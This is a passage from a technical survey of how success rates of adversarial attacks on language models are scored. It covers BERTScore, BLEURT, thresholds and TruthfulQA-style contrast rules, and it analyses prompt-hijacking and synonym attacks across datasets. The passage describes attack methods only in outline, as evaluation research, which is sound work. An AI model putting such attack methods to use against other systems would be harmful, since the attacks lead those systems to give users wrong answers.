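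BERTScore applies a fixed rule, so it needs no human ratings, and a user can inspect the matches to see which tokens lowered the score. Swapping the two texts leaves its unweighted F1 unchanged. BLEURT learns from human ratings, so it can learn differences that token matching misses, and users can retrain it for a new task. A version without translation training became competitive at scoring descriptions generated from databases after training on 836 rated examples. But BLEURT gives a single number with no explanation, and that number reflects whatever the raters valued. Google Research acknowledges in the notes published with the code that ratings of meaning tended to follow ratings of fluency. This is a drawback in attack scoring because a wrong answer can be fluent.

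BLEURT scores also have no built-in pass mark. According to GitHub's *bleurt zh*, a version of the software with notes on earlier models, those models imitate ratings standardised for each annotator, so zero has no fixed meaning and users should not interpret absolute values. The newer BLEURT-20 model scores roughly from 0 for random output to 1 for perfect output, but scores can fall outside that range. Different BLEURT models give different scores for the same pair. If the user doesn't choose a model, the software loads a tiny test model that Google Research describes as very inaccurate.

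Google Research also recommends averaging BLEURT over many sentences because individual scores are noisy. Calculating an attack success rate requires judging each answer separately, and errors in those judgments do not necessarily cancel out.

BLEURT is still used to measure generation quality, for example in *Formal Semantic Control over Language Models* (2026), but its scores correlate only weakly with human judgments of correctness. In *BEAMetrics* (2021), a comparison of metrics on several text-generation tasks, its average correlation with those judgments was 14.3 on a scale where 100 is perfect. This was the highest of the metrics compared, but the word-overlap metrics ROUGE-1 and METEOR both reached 14.2.

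### Sentence embeddings and cross-encoders

Sentence-embedding similarity represents each text as one vector. A model called a bi-encoder processes the reference and the answer separately, and the score is the cosine similarity between the vectors. This is fast because an evaluator can embed each reference once and compare it with thousands of answers. However, one vector has to represent everything in the answer, and the evaluator has no token-by-token comparison to inspect.

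A cross-encoder, such as BLEURT, processes both texts together, so it can relate any word in one to any word in the other. It is slower than a bi-encoder because every new pair needs a full run of the model. Mustafazade and Ebbinghaus tested a cross-encoder called semantic answer similarity (SAS). For answer pairs with at least one word in common, its rank correlation with human labels was 0.74 on SQuAD and 0.65 on NQ-open, compared with 0.68 and 0.45 for a bi-encoder. The order of the texts can change a cross-encoder's score. SAS gave "11" and "eleven" a score of 0.09, but 0.89 in the reverse order.

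In their standard forms, these metrics compare only the two answers. They do not take the question as input, even when it is needed to tell which differences matter.

### Turning a score into a verdict with a threshold

The simplest rule accepts an answer if its score reaches a chosen threshold. A threshold is meaningful only for a particular metric and its settings. For example, the answer about rain has a raw BERTScore of 0.938 and a rescaled score of 0.64, so it passes a threshold of 0.90 before rescaling but fails afterward. An answer would need a raw score of about 0.983 to reach 0.90 after rescaling.

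Switching metrics can have the same effect. For the earlier answer "the NFL", Mustafazade and Ebbinghaus report 0.90 from SAS, 0.50 from the bi-encoder, and 0.43 and 0.44 from two versions of BERTScore. With a threshold of 0.60, this correct answer would pass only under SAS.

An evaluator can choose a threshold by having people judge a sample of answers and finding the threshold that best reproduces their verdicts. The sample should include attacked answers, since clean answers alone may not contain the kinds of errors an attack causes. If the evaluator changes the metric, model or layer, the old threshold no longer applies.

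### Comparing an answer with true and false references

A second approach asks whether an answer is closer to something true or to something false. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), in *TruthfulQA*, tested it on a benchmark of 817 questions that some people answer falsely because of a common misconception. Each question has several true and several false reference answers. The rule finds the closest reference of each kind and subtracts:

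contrast score = highest similarity to a true reference − highest similarity to a false reference

A positive contrast score means the answer is closer to the true references than to the false ones. For example, GPT-3 answered a question about cracking your knuckles by saying that you may develop arthritis. One true reference is "Nothing in particular happens if you crack your knuckles a lot." Suppose BLEURT scores the answer 0.62 against that reference and 0.91 against a false one that mentions arthritis (both scores are invented). A threshold of 0.60 on the true reference alone would accept the answer, but the contrast score is 0.62 − 0.91 = −0.29, so the rule rejects it. If the metric inflates both similarities by the same amount, the subtraction removes the inflation.

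Lin and colleagues relied on human judges for their main results and tested the contrast rule as a cheaper substitute. The table shows how often each automatic method agreed with the human verdict, in percent. The first method simply calls every answer false. GPT-judge is a version of GPT-3 that Lin and colleagues trained on human verdicts about the same questions:

| Source of the answers | Always "false" | Contrast with ROUGE-1 | Contrast with BLEURT | GPT-judge |
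|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, smallest model | 63.2 | 65.7 | 64.3 | 90.2 |
| GPT-3, largest model | 79.6 | 89.0 | 90.8 | 96.2 |
| Largest model, prompted to be truthful | 41.9 | 91.9 | 94.1 | 95.1 |
| Largest model, prompted to be untruthful | 87.5 | 84.8 | 82.3 | 93.6 |
| UnifiedQA, largest model | 46.1 | 68.1 | 70.5 | 91.1 |
| Human participant | 6.0 | 71.7 | 72.1 | 89.5 |

BLEURT's accuracy varied widely, and on the untruthful prompt it was less accurate than labeling every answer false. It beat ROUGE-1, which only counts shared words, on 16 of the 20 sets of answers, but usually by a few points at most. Much of the method's success may therefore come from having false references to compare against, regardless of the metric.

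This approach suits targeted attacks, because the attacker's chosen answer can serve as the false reference. In the earlier example of planted passages, an evaluator could test whether a response is closer to "Sam Altman" or "Tim Cook". Untargeted attacks are harder to score this way, because the model could give many wrong answers, and some will resemble the true reference more than any listed false one. TruthfulQA also counts "I have no comment" as true, unlike the usual scorers for untargeted attacks.

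TruthfulQA users now often avoid scoring free text. UK Government BEIS's *TruthfulQA* implementation, which has a changelog entry from February 2026, has the model choose a lettered option and reports accuracy. But *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a simple decision tree could reach 79.6% on the original multiple-choice version without access to the questions. *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* (Evans, Chua and Lin, 2025) now recommends a version with one true and one false option of similar length and format. It found that models performed much the same on the old and new versions, so past scores are probably still valid. *Truth Knows No Language* (Calvo Figueras, Sagarzazu and colleagues) used human evaluation and a language-model judge for free-text answers in Basque, Catalan, Galician and Spanish.

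## Why semantic metrics pass wrong answers

A threshold can separate correct answers from wrong ones only if the correct ones score higher. With BERTScore, they often don't when a wrong answer keeps most of the reference's wording. This is partly because the score is an average over all tokens, so a few wrong words have little effect, and partly because the embeddings place many words with different meanings close together.

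### One wrong token among many

Suppose the reference answer to the hotel question is "She needs 400 ml in total." and the model under attack replies "She needs 270 ml in total." The sentences differ only in the number, but the number is the answer-bearing token, so changing it makes the answer wrong.

Let both texts have n tokens. Assume that n − 1 of them find a perfect match, with a cosine similarity of 1, and that the wrong token's best match has a similarity of c. BERTScore's precision is the average of these values:

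P = ((n − 1) × 1 + c) / n = 1 − (1 − c) / n

If the best match for the reference's number also has similarity c, recall and F1 equal precision. The hotel sentence has seven tokens, counting the period, so with c = 0.8 the wrong answer scores 1 − 0.2/7 = 0.971.

The wrong token costs 1 − c in total however long the answer is, and averaging spreads that cost over n tokens. The table shows this dilution for c = 0.8. The third column rescales the score with a baseline of 0.83. In the last column, the model repeats the whole reference and adds a "not" whose best match is also 0.8:

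| Tokens in the reference | One token replaced | The same, rescaled | "Not" added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | −0.18 | 0.947 |
| 5 | 0.96 | 0.76 | 0.983 |
| 10 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.991 |
| 20 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.995 |
| 50 | 0.996 | 0.98 | 0.998 |

In a long answer, adding a "not" lowers the score about half as much as replacing a token. Every reference token still has a perfect match, so recall stays at 1 and only precision falls. Rescaling makes these drops about six times larger, but it enlarges the drops from harmless rewording by the same factor.

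Dilution occurs even when the wrong word doesn't resemble the right one. With c = 0, a 20-token answer with one wrong token would still score 0.95.

The derivation ignores that changing one token also shifts the contextual embeddings of its neighbors. If the other 19 tokens in a 20-token answer match at 0.98 instead of 1, the score falls from 0.99 to 0.971. However, a harmless synonym also shifts the neighbors, so this extra drop is not a reliable sign of an error.

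Weighting tokens by inverse document frequency (idf) makes some errors lower the score more and others less. If one reference token is mismatched, recall is 1 − w(1 − c)/W, where w is that token's weight, c is its similarity to the closest token in the answer, and W is the total weight of the reference. Suppose c is 0.8 and the other 19 tokens of a 20-token reference have an average weight of 1.5. A number that occurs in one of 100 references has a weight of 4.61, and getting it wrong lowers recall to 0.972. A "not" that occurs in 40 of the 100 has a weight of 0.92, and omitting it lowers recall only to 0.994.

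### Words that fit the same gap

BERT learned its embeddings largely by predicting hidden words from the words around them, so words that fit the same gap tend to get similar vectors. For example, "Monday" and "Tuesday" both fit "The office closes on ___", and "great" and "terrible" both fit "The food was ___". Swapping one word for the other can make an answer wrong while c stays high. When the words are opposites, Saadany and Orăsan (2021) call this the antonymy problem in *BLEU, METEOR, BERTScore*.

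The narrow cone described earlier leaves little room for c to fall in any case, because even unrelated words have similar vectors.

BERTScore's own developers published examples of both kinds of error. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues ranked 560 German-to-English translations by their similarity to the reference, once according to human ratings and once according to BERTScore, with rank 1 as the most similar. These are some of the pairs on which the two rankings disagreed strongly, in shortened form:

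| Reference | Translation | Human rank | BERTScore rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungary closed the border on Monday night | on Tuesday night | 413 | 135 |
| lack of knowledge of the German language | of English | 558 | 131 |
| his car was still running in the driveway | still in the driveway | 299 | 49 |
| a man about 5ft 11in tall | about 1.80 metres | 124 | 551 |
| multiple variables at play | several variables play a role | 30 | 446 |
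| the majority of staff are men | the men predominate among the staff | 77 | 525 |

No cut-off handles these six pairs correctly, because any that accepts the last three translations also accepts the wrong day and the wrong language. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues picked the pairs for their disagreement, so the table doesn't show how common such errors are.

A wrong answer can also contain the same words as the right one. "Flights from New York to Florida" and "Flights from Florida to New York" have the same tokens, so each token can match its counterpart, and only differences in the contextual vectors lower the score. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues tested this on 667 examples from PAWS, a dataset of sentence pairs made by swapping words. They measured the probability that a true paraphrase scores higher than a false one, where 0.5 is chance. BERTScore's F1 did best of the untrained metrics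 at 0.685, but it still ordered nearly a third of such comparisons wrongly. The next best untrained metric reached 0.650, and BLEU reached 0.527. A classifier trained on word-swapped examples reached 0.831.

### Two percent and twenty percent

Numbers are a hard case because they combine both causes. A changed number is often a single token in a long sentence, and almost any other number fits in its place. In an example from *FinNuE* (Huang, Lee and colleagues, 2025), "The company reported a 2% revenue increase" gets a BERTScore of 0.97 against the same sentence with 20%. The sentence has about eight tokens, so if all but the number matched perfectly, the formula above would put the similarity of "2" and "20" at about 0.76.

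The score can even be higher for the less accurate answer. Huang and colleagues found that "Revenue increased by 4%." scored 0.976 against the same sentence with 40%, but only 0.964 against the one with 3.56%. The tokenizer splits 3.56 into "3", "." and "56", which adds two tokens that need a match, while 40 is a single token that closely matches "4".

To test this more widely, Huang and colleagues took 9,227 sentences from social media, financial news and company filings and changed one number at a time. Some changes were random shifts of different sizes. Others followed rules, such as adding a decimal place or turning 1,000 into 10,000. They then checked whether BERTScore fell as the numerical difference grew. These are the results with a standard BERT model:

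| Test | Random changes | Rule-based changes |
|---|---|---|
| Score the closest variant above the farthest | 92.1% correct | 83.1% correct |
| Rank all variants of a sentence by distance (Kendall correlation) | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| Compare the size of changes made in two different sentences | 67.3% correct | 48.2% correct |

FinBERT, which had further training on financial documents, scored within two points of these accuracies. The paper's headline figure of 49% accuracy, about the level of chance, comes only from the last test with rule-based changes. BERTScore did much better when comparing variants of one sentence.

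The last test also has a questionable answer key. Huang and colleagues define the distance between two figures by the numerals alone, so "15M" counts as 15. One of their rules rewrites 110 million as 0.11 billion. These are the same amount, but the definition places them far apart, so the test would penalize a metric that correctly scored them as similar.

An attack scorer has to separate correct answers from wrong ones, which is different from judging magnitude. If the correct answer is 2%, then 3% and 200% are both wrong, and a correct paraphrase should score above either. *FinNuE* doesn't test correct paraphrases, so its accuracies don't show how many wrong numbers would pass a given threshold. The individual scores are more informative here, because a wrong answer that scores 0.97 would pass almost any raw threshold in use.

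### Conclusions drawn from negated evidence

*MedMeta* (Ha, Favre and Portet, 2026) tested BERTScore on longer answers in which the central claim was wrong. Ha and colleagues collected 81 medical meta-analyses, which are studies that combine the results of earlier ones. They gave the abstracts of the earlier studies to seven model configurations, had each write a conclusion, and compared it with the published one. In a second condition, they first negated the factual claims in all the abstracts, and the models wrote coherent but false conclusions from the reversed evidence.

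A panel of three language models rated the conclusions from 0 to 5. For Gemini Flash 2.5, the average rating fell from 3.16 with the true abstracts to 1.01 with the negated ones. Its average BERTScore fell only from 0.855 to 0.845, a drop smaller than the standard error of either figure. For five of the seven configurations, the false conclusions had a slightly higher average BERTScore than those based on true evidence.

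Raw scores of about 0.84 are close to the baseline of roughly 0.83 for unrelated English sentences under BERTScore's default model. If Ha and colleagues used a similar model, even the conclusions drawn from true evidence scored barely above that baseline. The metric may therefore have failed because differences in wording lowered every score to near the bottom of the usable range, and not because one negation had little effect among many matching tokens. Either way, no threshold on these scores could reliably identify the false conclusions.

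A panel of language models produced the ratings that establish the contrast, and the human check on the panel was limited. Raters with medical or biological training scored conclusions for 20 of the meta-analyses, and their scores correlated with the panel's at 0.65 to 0.81. These human raters did not score any conclusions based on negated abstracts.

### Errors in sentiment and other stress tests

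Saadany and Orăsan changed one word in each of 100 restaurant reviews, once without affecting the opinion and once reversing it. In "But the staff was so horrible to us", the harmless edit replaced "us" with "him", and the harmful edit replaced "horrible" with "nice". On a scale of 0 to 1, the average scores for the two kinds of edit differed by at most 0.03 on each metric they tested (BLEU, METEOR and BERTScore). Reviews with the harmful edit still had an average BERTScore of 0.85.

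BERTScore did better on real translation errors. Saadany and Orăsan collected 1,700 tweets, had Twitter's translation system translate them, and asked native speakers to mark errors of sentiment. On tweets originally in English, the average BERTScore fell steadily as the number of sentiment errors rose. On those from Arabic and Spanish, the gap between correct and incorrect translations was only eight points. Individual scores also varied so widely that no threshold could separate all the correct translations from the incorrect ones. A translation with "anger" instead of "happiness" scored 0.89, while one that began "My love is like clouds" scored only 0.52 against the reference "Sweetie like clouds", although annotators judged its sentiment correct.

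He, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, found a more favorable result for BERTScore. They added one type of error at a time to human translations and summaries, and checked whether the average score fell as the errors increased. BERTScore passed most of the tests, including the one for negation in translated sentences.

That result is compatible with the failures above because the passing standard is so low. A metric passes if negation lowers its average score from 0.96 to 0.95. Scoring an attack requires much more, because the negated sentences must fall below a threshold that correct answers exceed.

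He and colleagues also searched for edits that BERTScore would miss. They found, for instance, that changing "seven coworkers" to "eight" raised the score by 0.28%. They then tried to generalize these edits into rules and apply them to the whole dataset, but the edits misled BERTScore on only some of the sentences. BERTScore therefore doesn't miss every changed number, and a few striking examples can't establish how often it does.

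### What is known about BLEURT

The dilution formula does not apply to BLEURT, which does not average over tokens. Its network processes both texts together and could, in principle, lower the score sharply for one changed digit. Its training gives some reason to expect this, because one of the training signals was an estimate of contradiction. But other signals included BERTScore and word-overlap measures, which give high scores to near copies.

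Most of the evidence on BLEURT comes from translation, because *FinNuE*, *MedMeta* and the sentiment study did not test it. *DEMETR* (Karpinska, Raj and colleagues, 2022) has about 31,000 test cases built from ten languages translated into English. Each case pairs a good machine translation with a copy that contains a single error, such as a wrong number, a replaced name, an added negation or a word swapped for its opposite. A metric passes if it scores the good translation higher than the copy when comparing each with a human reference. When the error was a word swapped for its opposite, BLEURT-20 passed 98.7% of cases and BERTScore passed 98.3%.

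These high figures come from an easier task than scoring an attack. The two versions differ in only one word, so even a tiny drop in the score counts as a pass. An evaluator scoring an attacked answer has no otherwise identical copy without the error. The size of the drop matters more, and Karpinska and colleagues also measured it. *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems* (2023) notes that, of the 14 metrics they compared, BERTScore was the most sensitive to both negation (0.21) and opposites (0.15). BLEURT was among the 14, so its training on altered sentences did not make it more sensitive to these errors than BERTScore.

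The same paper retrained BLEURT to respond to negation. The result, NegBLEURT, was more sensitive to negation and opposites than any other metric tested, and it detected other errors at least as well as BLEURT-20. So the weakness comes at least partly from the training data rather than the design. Two sentence-embedding models in the test, one of them also retrained for negation, were insensitive to most of the errors.

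There is less evidence about numbers. Karpinska and colleagues report that metrics sometimes had difficulty distinguishing minor errors, such as missing punctuation, from serious ones, such as a wrong number or gender. This finding is about the metrics in general. All their references were 15 to 25 words long, so the results may not hold for BLEURT on one-word answers or whole paragraphs.

He et al. found that BLEURT, like BERTScore, passed their negation test on translated sentences by the same low standard. It did worse on repetition. When they added ten copies of a translation's last four tokens, the average BLEURT score fell from 0.716 to 0.666, but with 30 copies it rose to 0.689. An attack that makes a model repeat itself could therefore lower its BLEURT score very little.

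BLEURT can give high scores to off-topic answers as well as to near copies. *BLEURT Has Universal Translations* (2023) reports that an English-to-German translation model trained to maximise its BLEURT score began to produce a few very similar, high-scoring sentences whatever the source text. Such cases should be rarer in ordinary attacks on a language model, which don't optimise the answer against BLEURT.

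*ACES* (Amrhein, Moghe and Guillou, 2022) tested metrics on 68 kinds of translation error and recommended that developers give more weight to the source text and less to surface overlap with the reference. In question answering, the question corresponds to the source text, but standard BERTScore and BLEURT do not use it.

### Correct answers with low scores

The last three rows of the translation table show the opposite error, in which good translations score too low. BERTScore ranked 1.80 metres near the bottom as a translation of 5ft 11in because it compares embeddings and does not convert units. It also ranked fluent paraphrases far lower than people did. An evaluator who raises the threshold to exclude wrong numbers will also reject more good answers like these.

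Extra words also lower the score. Suppose the reference is "400" and the model correctly answers "She needs 400 ml in total." If the number has a match score of 1 and each of the six other tokens has a best match of 0.8, precision is (1 + 6 × 0.8)/7 = 0.829. Recall is 1, and F1 is 0.906. The wrong answer "She needs 270 ml in total." scored higher, at 0.971, against a full-sentence reference. A dataset that mixes short and long references may therefore have no single threshold that separates correct answers from wrong ones.

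Recall alone would give the correct sentence a perfect score. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues found some support for using it in a test on shortened texts, where recall had a correlation of 0.64 with human ratings of meaning and precision had 0.36. But in the simplified calculation, recall ignores an added "not", as containment match does. When He and colleagues cut off the ends of news summaries, precision rose enough to cancel the fall in recall, so F1 did not reflect the missing information. He and colleagues recommend reporting precision, recall and F1 together, or giving more weight to recall.

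In *Robustness Tests for Automatic Machine Translation Metrics with Adversarial Attacks*, Huang and Baldwin (2023) looked for edits that metrics penalize too severely. They used four attack methods to alter German-to-English translations until the score from BERTScore, BLEURT or COMET fell by more than one standard deviation. They asked people to rate how well the original and altered translations preserved the meaning of the reference. In one example, changing "just a large pot" to "just a large casserole" lowered COMET's score by 2.44 standard deviations and the human rating by 0.95.

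This comparison covered 36 combinations of metric, attack method and year of data. In 25 of them, the metric's score fell significantly more than the human rating. The translations with the greatest disagreement were also slightly shorter than the rest.

This seems to contradict the evidence that metrics are too lenient, but the two sets of studies chose their edits differently. Saadany and Orăsan changed words in ways that reversed the meaning and found that scores fell only slightly. Huang and Baldwin searched for edits that caused large drops, then found that people judged the damage to be milder than the scores implied. A metric is likely to look too harsh on cases selected for their large drops, so this result does not show that metrics over-penalise errors in general. Both findings are consistent with a score that depends more on how much the wording changes than on how much the change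 matters.

Huang and Baldwin also found inconsistencies that can be detected without human ratings. In one case, adding the word "good" to a translation barely reduced its BERTScore against its own earlier version, but reduced its score against the reference considerably more. In a search of 4,000 translations, the most effective attack method found such cases in 2.6% to 5.8% of translations, depending on the year of the data. If an attacked answer's score is near the threshold, an equally unimportant word could change the verdict.

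### Testing a threshold with deliberately wrong answers

A high BERTScore on an attacked answer is evidence that most of its tokens have close counterparts in the reference. The answer is therefore unlikely to be a refusal or to address another subject, but the score is only weak evidence that a key number, name or negation is correct. A high BLEURT score means that the answer resembles those that human raters scored well, but the answer can still be wrong.

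An evaluator can measure this weakness before scoring an attack by using the method of *DEMETR*. They change only the answer-bearing token in each reference answer, then score the altered version against the original to see how high a wrong answer can score. For a 20-token reference and c = 0.8, the simplified formula gives 0.99. The evaluator can then collect correct answers in the model's own wording and count how many score higher than the altered references. The correct answer "due to heavy rain" from the earlier example had a raw score of only 0.938. If most correct answers score lower than the altered references, moving the threshold will only trade one kind of error for the other, and the evaluator needs a scorer that checks the answer-bearing token.

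## Why short answers appear easier to change than long ones

*Semantic-Preserving Prompt Hijacking*, the study that supplied the hotel question, reports that its attack works far better on questions with numerical answers than on questions with answers in words. In the revised version of the paper, the attack success rate (ASR) averages about 72% over nine models on GSM8K's arithmetic problems and about 19% on SQuAD's reading questions. However, the study scored numbers and text by different rules, and a related study found the opposite order, so these results don't establish that short answers are easier to change than long ones.

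### Six datasets and 12 models

The first version of the paper covered 12 models and six datasets. These are averages of its printed figures, in percent:

| Dataset | Kind of answer | Clean accuracy | Attack accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | number | 33 | 6 | 78 |
| SVAMP (simple math problems) | number | 47 | 19 | 56 |
| MathQA | number | 18 | 11 | 54 |
| SQuAD | words from a passage | 33 | 25 | 26 |
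| StrategyQA | yes or no | 49 | 41 | 15 |
| MovieQA | words about a film | 59 | 53 | 9 |

Answer length doesn't explain this order. StrategyQA has the shortest answers of all, and only MovieQA has a lower ASR.

Clean accuracy doesn't explain the gap between GSM8K and SQuAD either. Models answered about 33% of questions correctly on both before the attack, so the ASR divides the number of lost answers by similar totals. Under attack, they lost 27 correct answers per 100 questions on GSM8K and only eight on SQuAD.

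Some of the figures are unreliable. For three of the 12 models, the SVAMP and SQuAD entries are identical to the hundredth of a point in both clean and attack accuracy. At least one entry in each pair is almost certainly a copying mistake. The gap remains without those models, with an average ASR of 60% on SVAMP and 19% on SQuAD.

The first version's explanation is brief and hard to follow. It seems to be that rewording a question works poorly when the question requires reasoning about meaning. That would not explain why GSM8K, whose problems take several steps of reasoning, was the easiest dataset to attack.

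### A strict rule for numbers and a loose one for text

The scoring rules offer another explanation. A number must match the reference exactly, even in format. For text, the scorer compares the set of words in the response with the set of words in the reference answer:

- If the reference has one or two words, the response must contain all of them.
- If the reference has three or more words, the response must share more than two words with it.

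Suppose a question asks which treaty ended the Seven Years' War and when, and the reference answer is "the Treaty of Paris in 1763". Under attack, the model answers "the Treaty of Utrecht in 1713", which gives the wrong treaty and year. The two answers share "the", "Treaty", "of" and "in", so the model's answer passes and the attack is counted as a failure.

As printed, the rule counts common words, so "the price of fish in Rome" would pass too. The correct answer "Paris, 1763" fails because it shares only two words with the reference. The study's prompt asked for brief answers, which makes it more likely that correct answers are marked wrong.

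Unlike token F1, this rule requires three shared words regardless of the reference's length, so it is more lenient with longer references. A response must contain every word of a three-word reference, but only half the words of a six-word reference and 15% of a 20-word one.

### How the same damage can favor either length

A simple model shows how much the rule matters. Suppose an attack corrupts each token of a correct answer with probability q, replacing it with a word that isn't in the reference. Assume that the corruptions are independent, that every token is a different word, and that the answer has n tokens. The chance that the answer still passes whole-string exact match is:

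(1 − q)ⁿ

For a reference of three or more words, the chance that it passes the shared-word rule is:

Σ C(n, k) × (1 − q)ᵏ × qⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 3 to n

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k tokens survive. A third scorer could check only a single answer-bearing token, which survives with probability 1 − q at any length. With q = 0.1, these are the chances that an answer passes:

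| Tokens in the answer | Whole-string exact match | Shared-word rule | One answer-bearing token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 3 | 73% | 73% | 90% |
| 5 | 59% | 99% | 90% |
| 10 | 35% | over 99.9% | 90% |
| 20 | 12% | over 99.9% | 90% |

A one-token number has an ASR of 10% under all three rules. At the same corruption rate, a 20-token answer has an ASR of 88% under whole-string exact match and almost zero under the shared-word rule. Long answers can therefore look much more fragile or much more robust than short ones, depending on the rule. Even if the attack corrupted 90% of tokens, about 32% of the 20-token answers would still pass the shared-word rule.

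Repeated attempts widen the gap between short and long answers. If an attacker tries ten rewordings, each with an independent 10% chance of changing a one-token answer, the chance that at least one succeeds is 65%. For a 20-token answer scored by the shared-word rule, the chance that any of the ten succeeds remains close to zero.

Real errors are not independent, since a model that names the wrong treaty will usually get the date wrong as well. If attacks mostly replaced whole answers at once, length would matter much less under exact match, and the shared-word rule would accept some replacements because they share words such as "the" and "of" with the original answer.

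The model also overestimates how much the rule helps on SQuAD, where many references have only one to three words. For these references, the response must contain every word, though other words may surround them. The loose rule for longer references therefore probably explains only part of the low rate on SQuAD.

### Causes that a fair scorer would not remove

Even if a careful person, rather than a metric, judged every answer, several differences between the datasets could still produce a gap between short and long answers. The explanations below are inferences, since the prompt-hijacking study did not test them separately.

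In a multi-step arithmetic problem, an early error carries through to the final answer. In the hotel question, counting 27 guests instead of 40 leads to the wrong total even if the multiplication is correct. If a rewording gives each of five steps a 5% chance of going wrong, the final number is right 77% of the time, compared with 95% for a one-step problem. The higher ASR on GSM8K than on SVAMP fits this explanation. Both have numerical answers, which the study scored by the same rule, but SVAMP's problems are simpler.

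A single wrong digit also makes a numeric answer wrong. A sentence may depend on one token too, as "She needs 400 ml in total" does, and then a fair scorer gives it no advantage over the number alone. A longer answer is easier to spoil when the extra length adds requirements. An answer that must name both a treaty and a year has two tokens that can go wrong, so in the simple model above it survives 81% of the time, compared with 90% for a single number.

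Redundancy can make a long answer harder to change than a bare number. A model that has already written "40 guests at 10 ml each" is more likely to continue with 400, because each word it generates depends on the words before it. If one of several otherwise consistent statements contains an error, a reader may also be able to work out the intended answer from the others.

In reading comprehension tasks, the model may be given a passage that contains the answer. An attack that rewords only the question leaves the passage intact, so the model can still find the answer even if the new question is clumsily worded. However, the prompt-hijacking study may not have supplied passages. Its published prompts mention only questions, and GPT-4's accuracy on SQuAD before any attack was 52%, which is low for a task where the answer is in the supplied text.

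On yes-or-no questions, correct guesses lower the measured ASR. If an attack reduces the model to guessing on 30% of the questions it first got right, about half of those guesses will be correct, and the measured ASR will be about 15%. A random guess at a GSM8K answer would almost never be right. The 12 models' average clean accuracy on StrategyQA was 49%, about what guessing would give, so the low ASR there is poor evidence that the models understood the questions and resisted the attack.

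Small edits are also more likely to accidentally change the correct answer to a math question. Replacing "each" with "all" can change how many times the model should multiply, while the same swap in a question about a film may not affect the answer. The edited math question could still pass the study's similarity cut-off for questions, and the study would then count a correct answer to it as a failure.

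### Results in the opposite order

One comparison in the same paper goes in the opposite direction from its main result. On GPT-3.5, the paper's attack had a reported success rate of 83% on SQuAD 2.0 and 61% on the Math dataset. SQuAD 2.0 adds questions that cannot be answered from the passage, so a model can also fail by answering when it should decline.

The comparison includes eight other attacks. Of all nine, five did better on SQuAD 2.0 and four on Math. TextFooler, the word-substitution attack from *Is BERT Really Robust?*, scored 79% on SQuAD 2.0 and 35% on Math, while StressTest scored 2% on SQuAD 2.0 and 45% on Math. If short answers were inherently easier to change, which dataset is easier should not depend this much on the attack. The figures for the older attacks come from another benchmark, PromptBench, so their scoring may differ from the paper's.

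In *Target-driven Attack for Large Language Models*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2024) found the reverse order in a larger experiment. They attacked five models on 300 questions from each of eight datasets, and used the same formulas for clean accuracy, attack accuracy and ASR as the prompt-hijacking study. One of their attacks replaces words with synonyms, and the other inserts a misleading sentence at the start of the question.

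With the synonym attack, GPT-4's ASR was 58.44% on SQuAD 2.0 and 27.59% on Math. The two studies also disagree on other datasets. The table shows their results for GPT-4, in percent:

| Dataset | Prompt hijacking: clean accuracy | Prompt hijacking: ASR | Synonym attack: clean accuracy | Synonym attack: ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 27.5 | 90.9 | 85.3 | 44.2 |
| SVAMP | 84.7 | 55.1 | 96.7 | 23.0 |
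| StrategyQA | 57.3 | 23.8 | 86.2 | 35.2 |
| SQuAD (2.0 for the synonym attack) | 51.8 | 37.4 | 96.7 | 58.4 |

The synonym attack's success rate, averaged over the five models, was 52% on SQuAD 2.0, 41% on GSM8K, 34% on Math and 21% on SVAMP. Zhang, Jin and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 is more robust on "objective" questions such as math than on "subjective" ones such as SQuAD 2.0. But SQuAD 2.0 asks about facts in a passage, so it isn't subjective in the usual sense. GPT-4's clean accuracy of 97% suggests it was given the passage. If so, having a text to copy from did not make the answers harder to change.

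Some of the attack success rates in this evidence don't match the two accuracies beside them. Recomputing the rates from those accuracies confirms the synonym attack's results on seven of the eight datasets, including SQuAD 2.0 and Math, but the rates for the eighth, a set of web-based questions, are off by up to 27 points. For the misleading-sentence attack, ten of the 40 rates are off by more than one point.

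One of these errors affects the comparison between math and reading. For GPT-4 on Math, the paper reports a clean accuracy of 98.33%, an attack accuracy of 26.95% and an ASR of 36.80%. The formula gives an ASR of 72.6%, which is above the 68.8% for SQuAD 2.0, while the reported ASR is far below it. Either the attack accuracy or the reported ASR must be wrong, and we can't tell which from the paper. The same set of results lists identical attack accuracies for GSM8K and Commonsense QA on all five models, probably because someone copied a column.

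The Math results are doubtful for other reasons. The paper cites the MATH dataset of competition problems, yet it reports a clean accuracy of 79% on Math for Llama-2-7B, a small model that reached only 45% on the grade-school problems in GSM8K. The questions may have been easier than those in MATH, or the scorer may have accepted wrong answers.

In a separate comparison with other methods, the synonym attack's success rate against ChatGPT-3.5 was 81% on Math and 79% on SQuAD 2.0. Against GPT-3.5 Turbo in the main experiment, it was 32% and 53%. According to the paper, these are different versions of the model, but that seems a weak explanation for a 49-point difference on Math. The study shows that attacks do not always succeed more often on numerical answers, but its results are not reliable enough to establish that they generally succeed less often.

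### How many questions lie behind a rate of 91%

GPT-4's clean accuracy on GSM8K was 85% in the synonym study but only 27.5% in the prompt-hijacking study. The likely cause is that the prompt-hijacking study's instructions required "the numerical answers directly, without giving the intermediate steps". GPT-4 still scored 85% on SVAMP with this prompt, so the restriction mostly hurt it on problems with more steps. It also prevented the model from checking or correcting its work, which people would normally want it to do on such problems.

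A clean accuracy of 27.5% leaves few items for calculating the ASR, especially if the study used few questions. The stated sample is 1,000 questions in the revised paper and 300 in the first version. But all 24 GSM8K accuracies in the first version's main results are multiples of 2.5%, as they would be with 40 questions. GPT-4's 27.5% is impossible with 300 questions because it would require 82.5 correct answers.

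The other datasets don't show this pattern. Almost all of the SQuAD figures fit a sample of 299 questions, and the StrategyQA figures mostly fit 300. The paper never states that the GSM8K sample was 40, and a few GSM8K figures in the additional experiments, such as 6.25%, don't fit that size. The sample of 40 is therefore an inference, although the evidence for it is strong.

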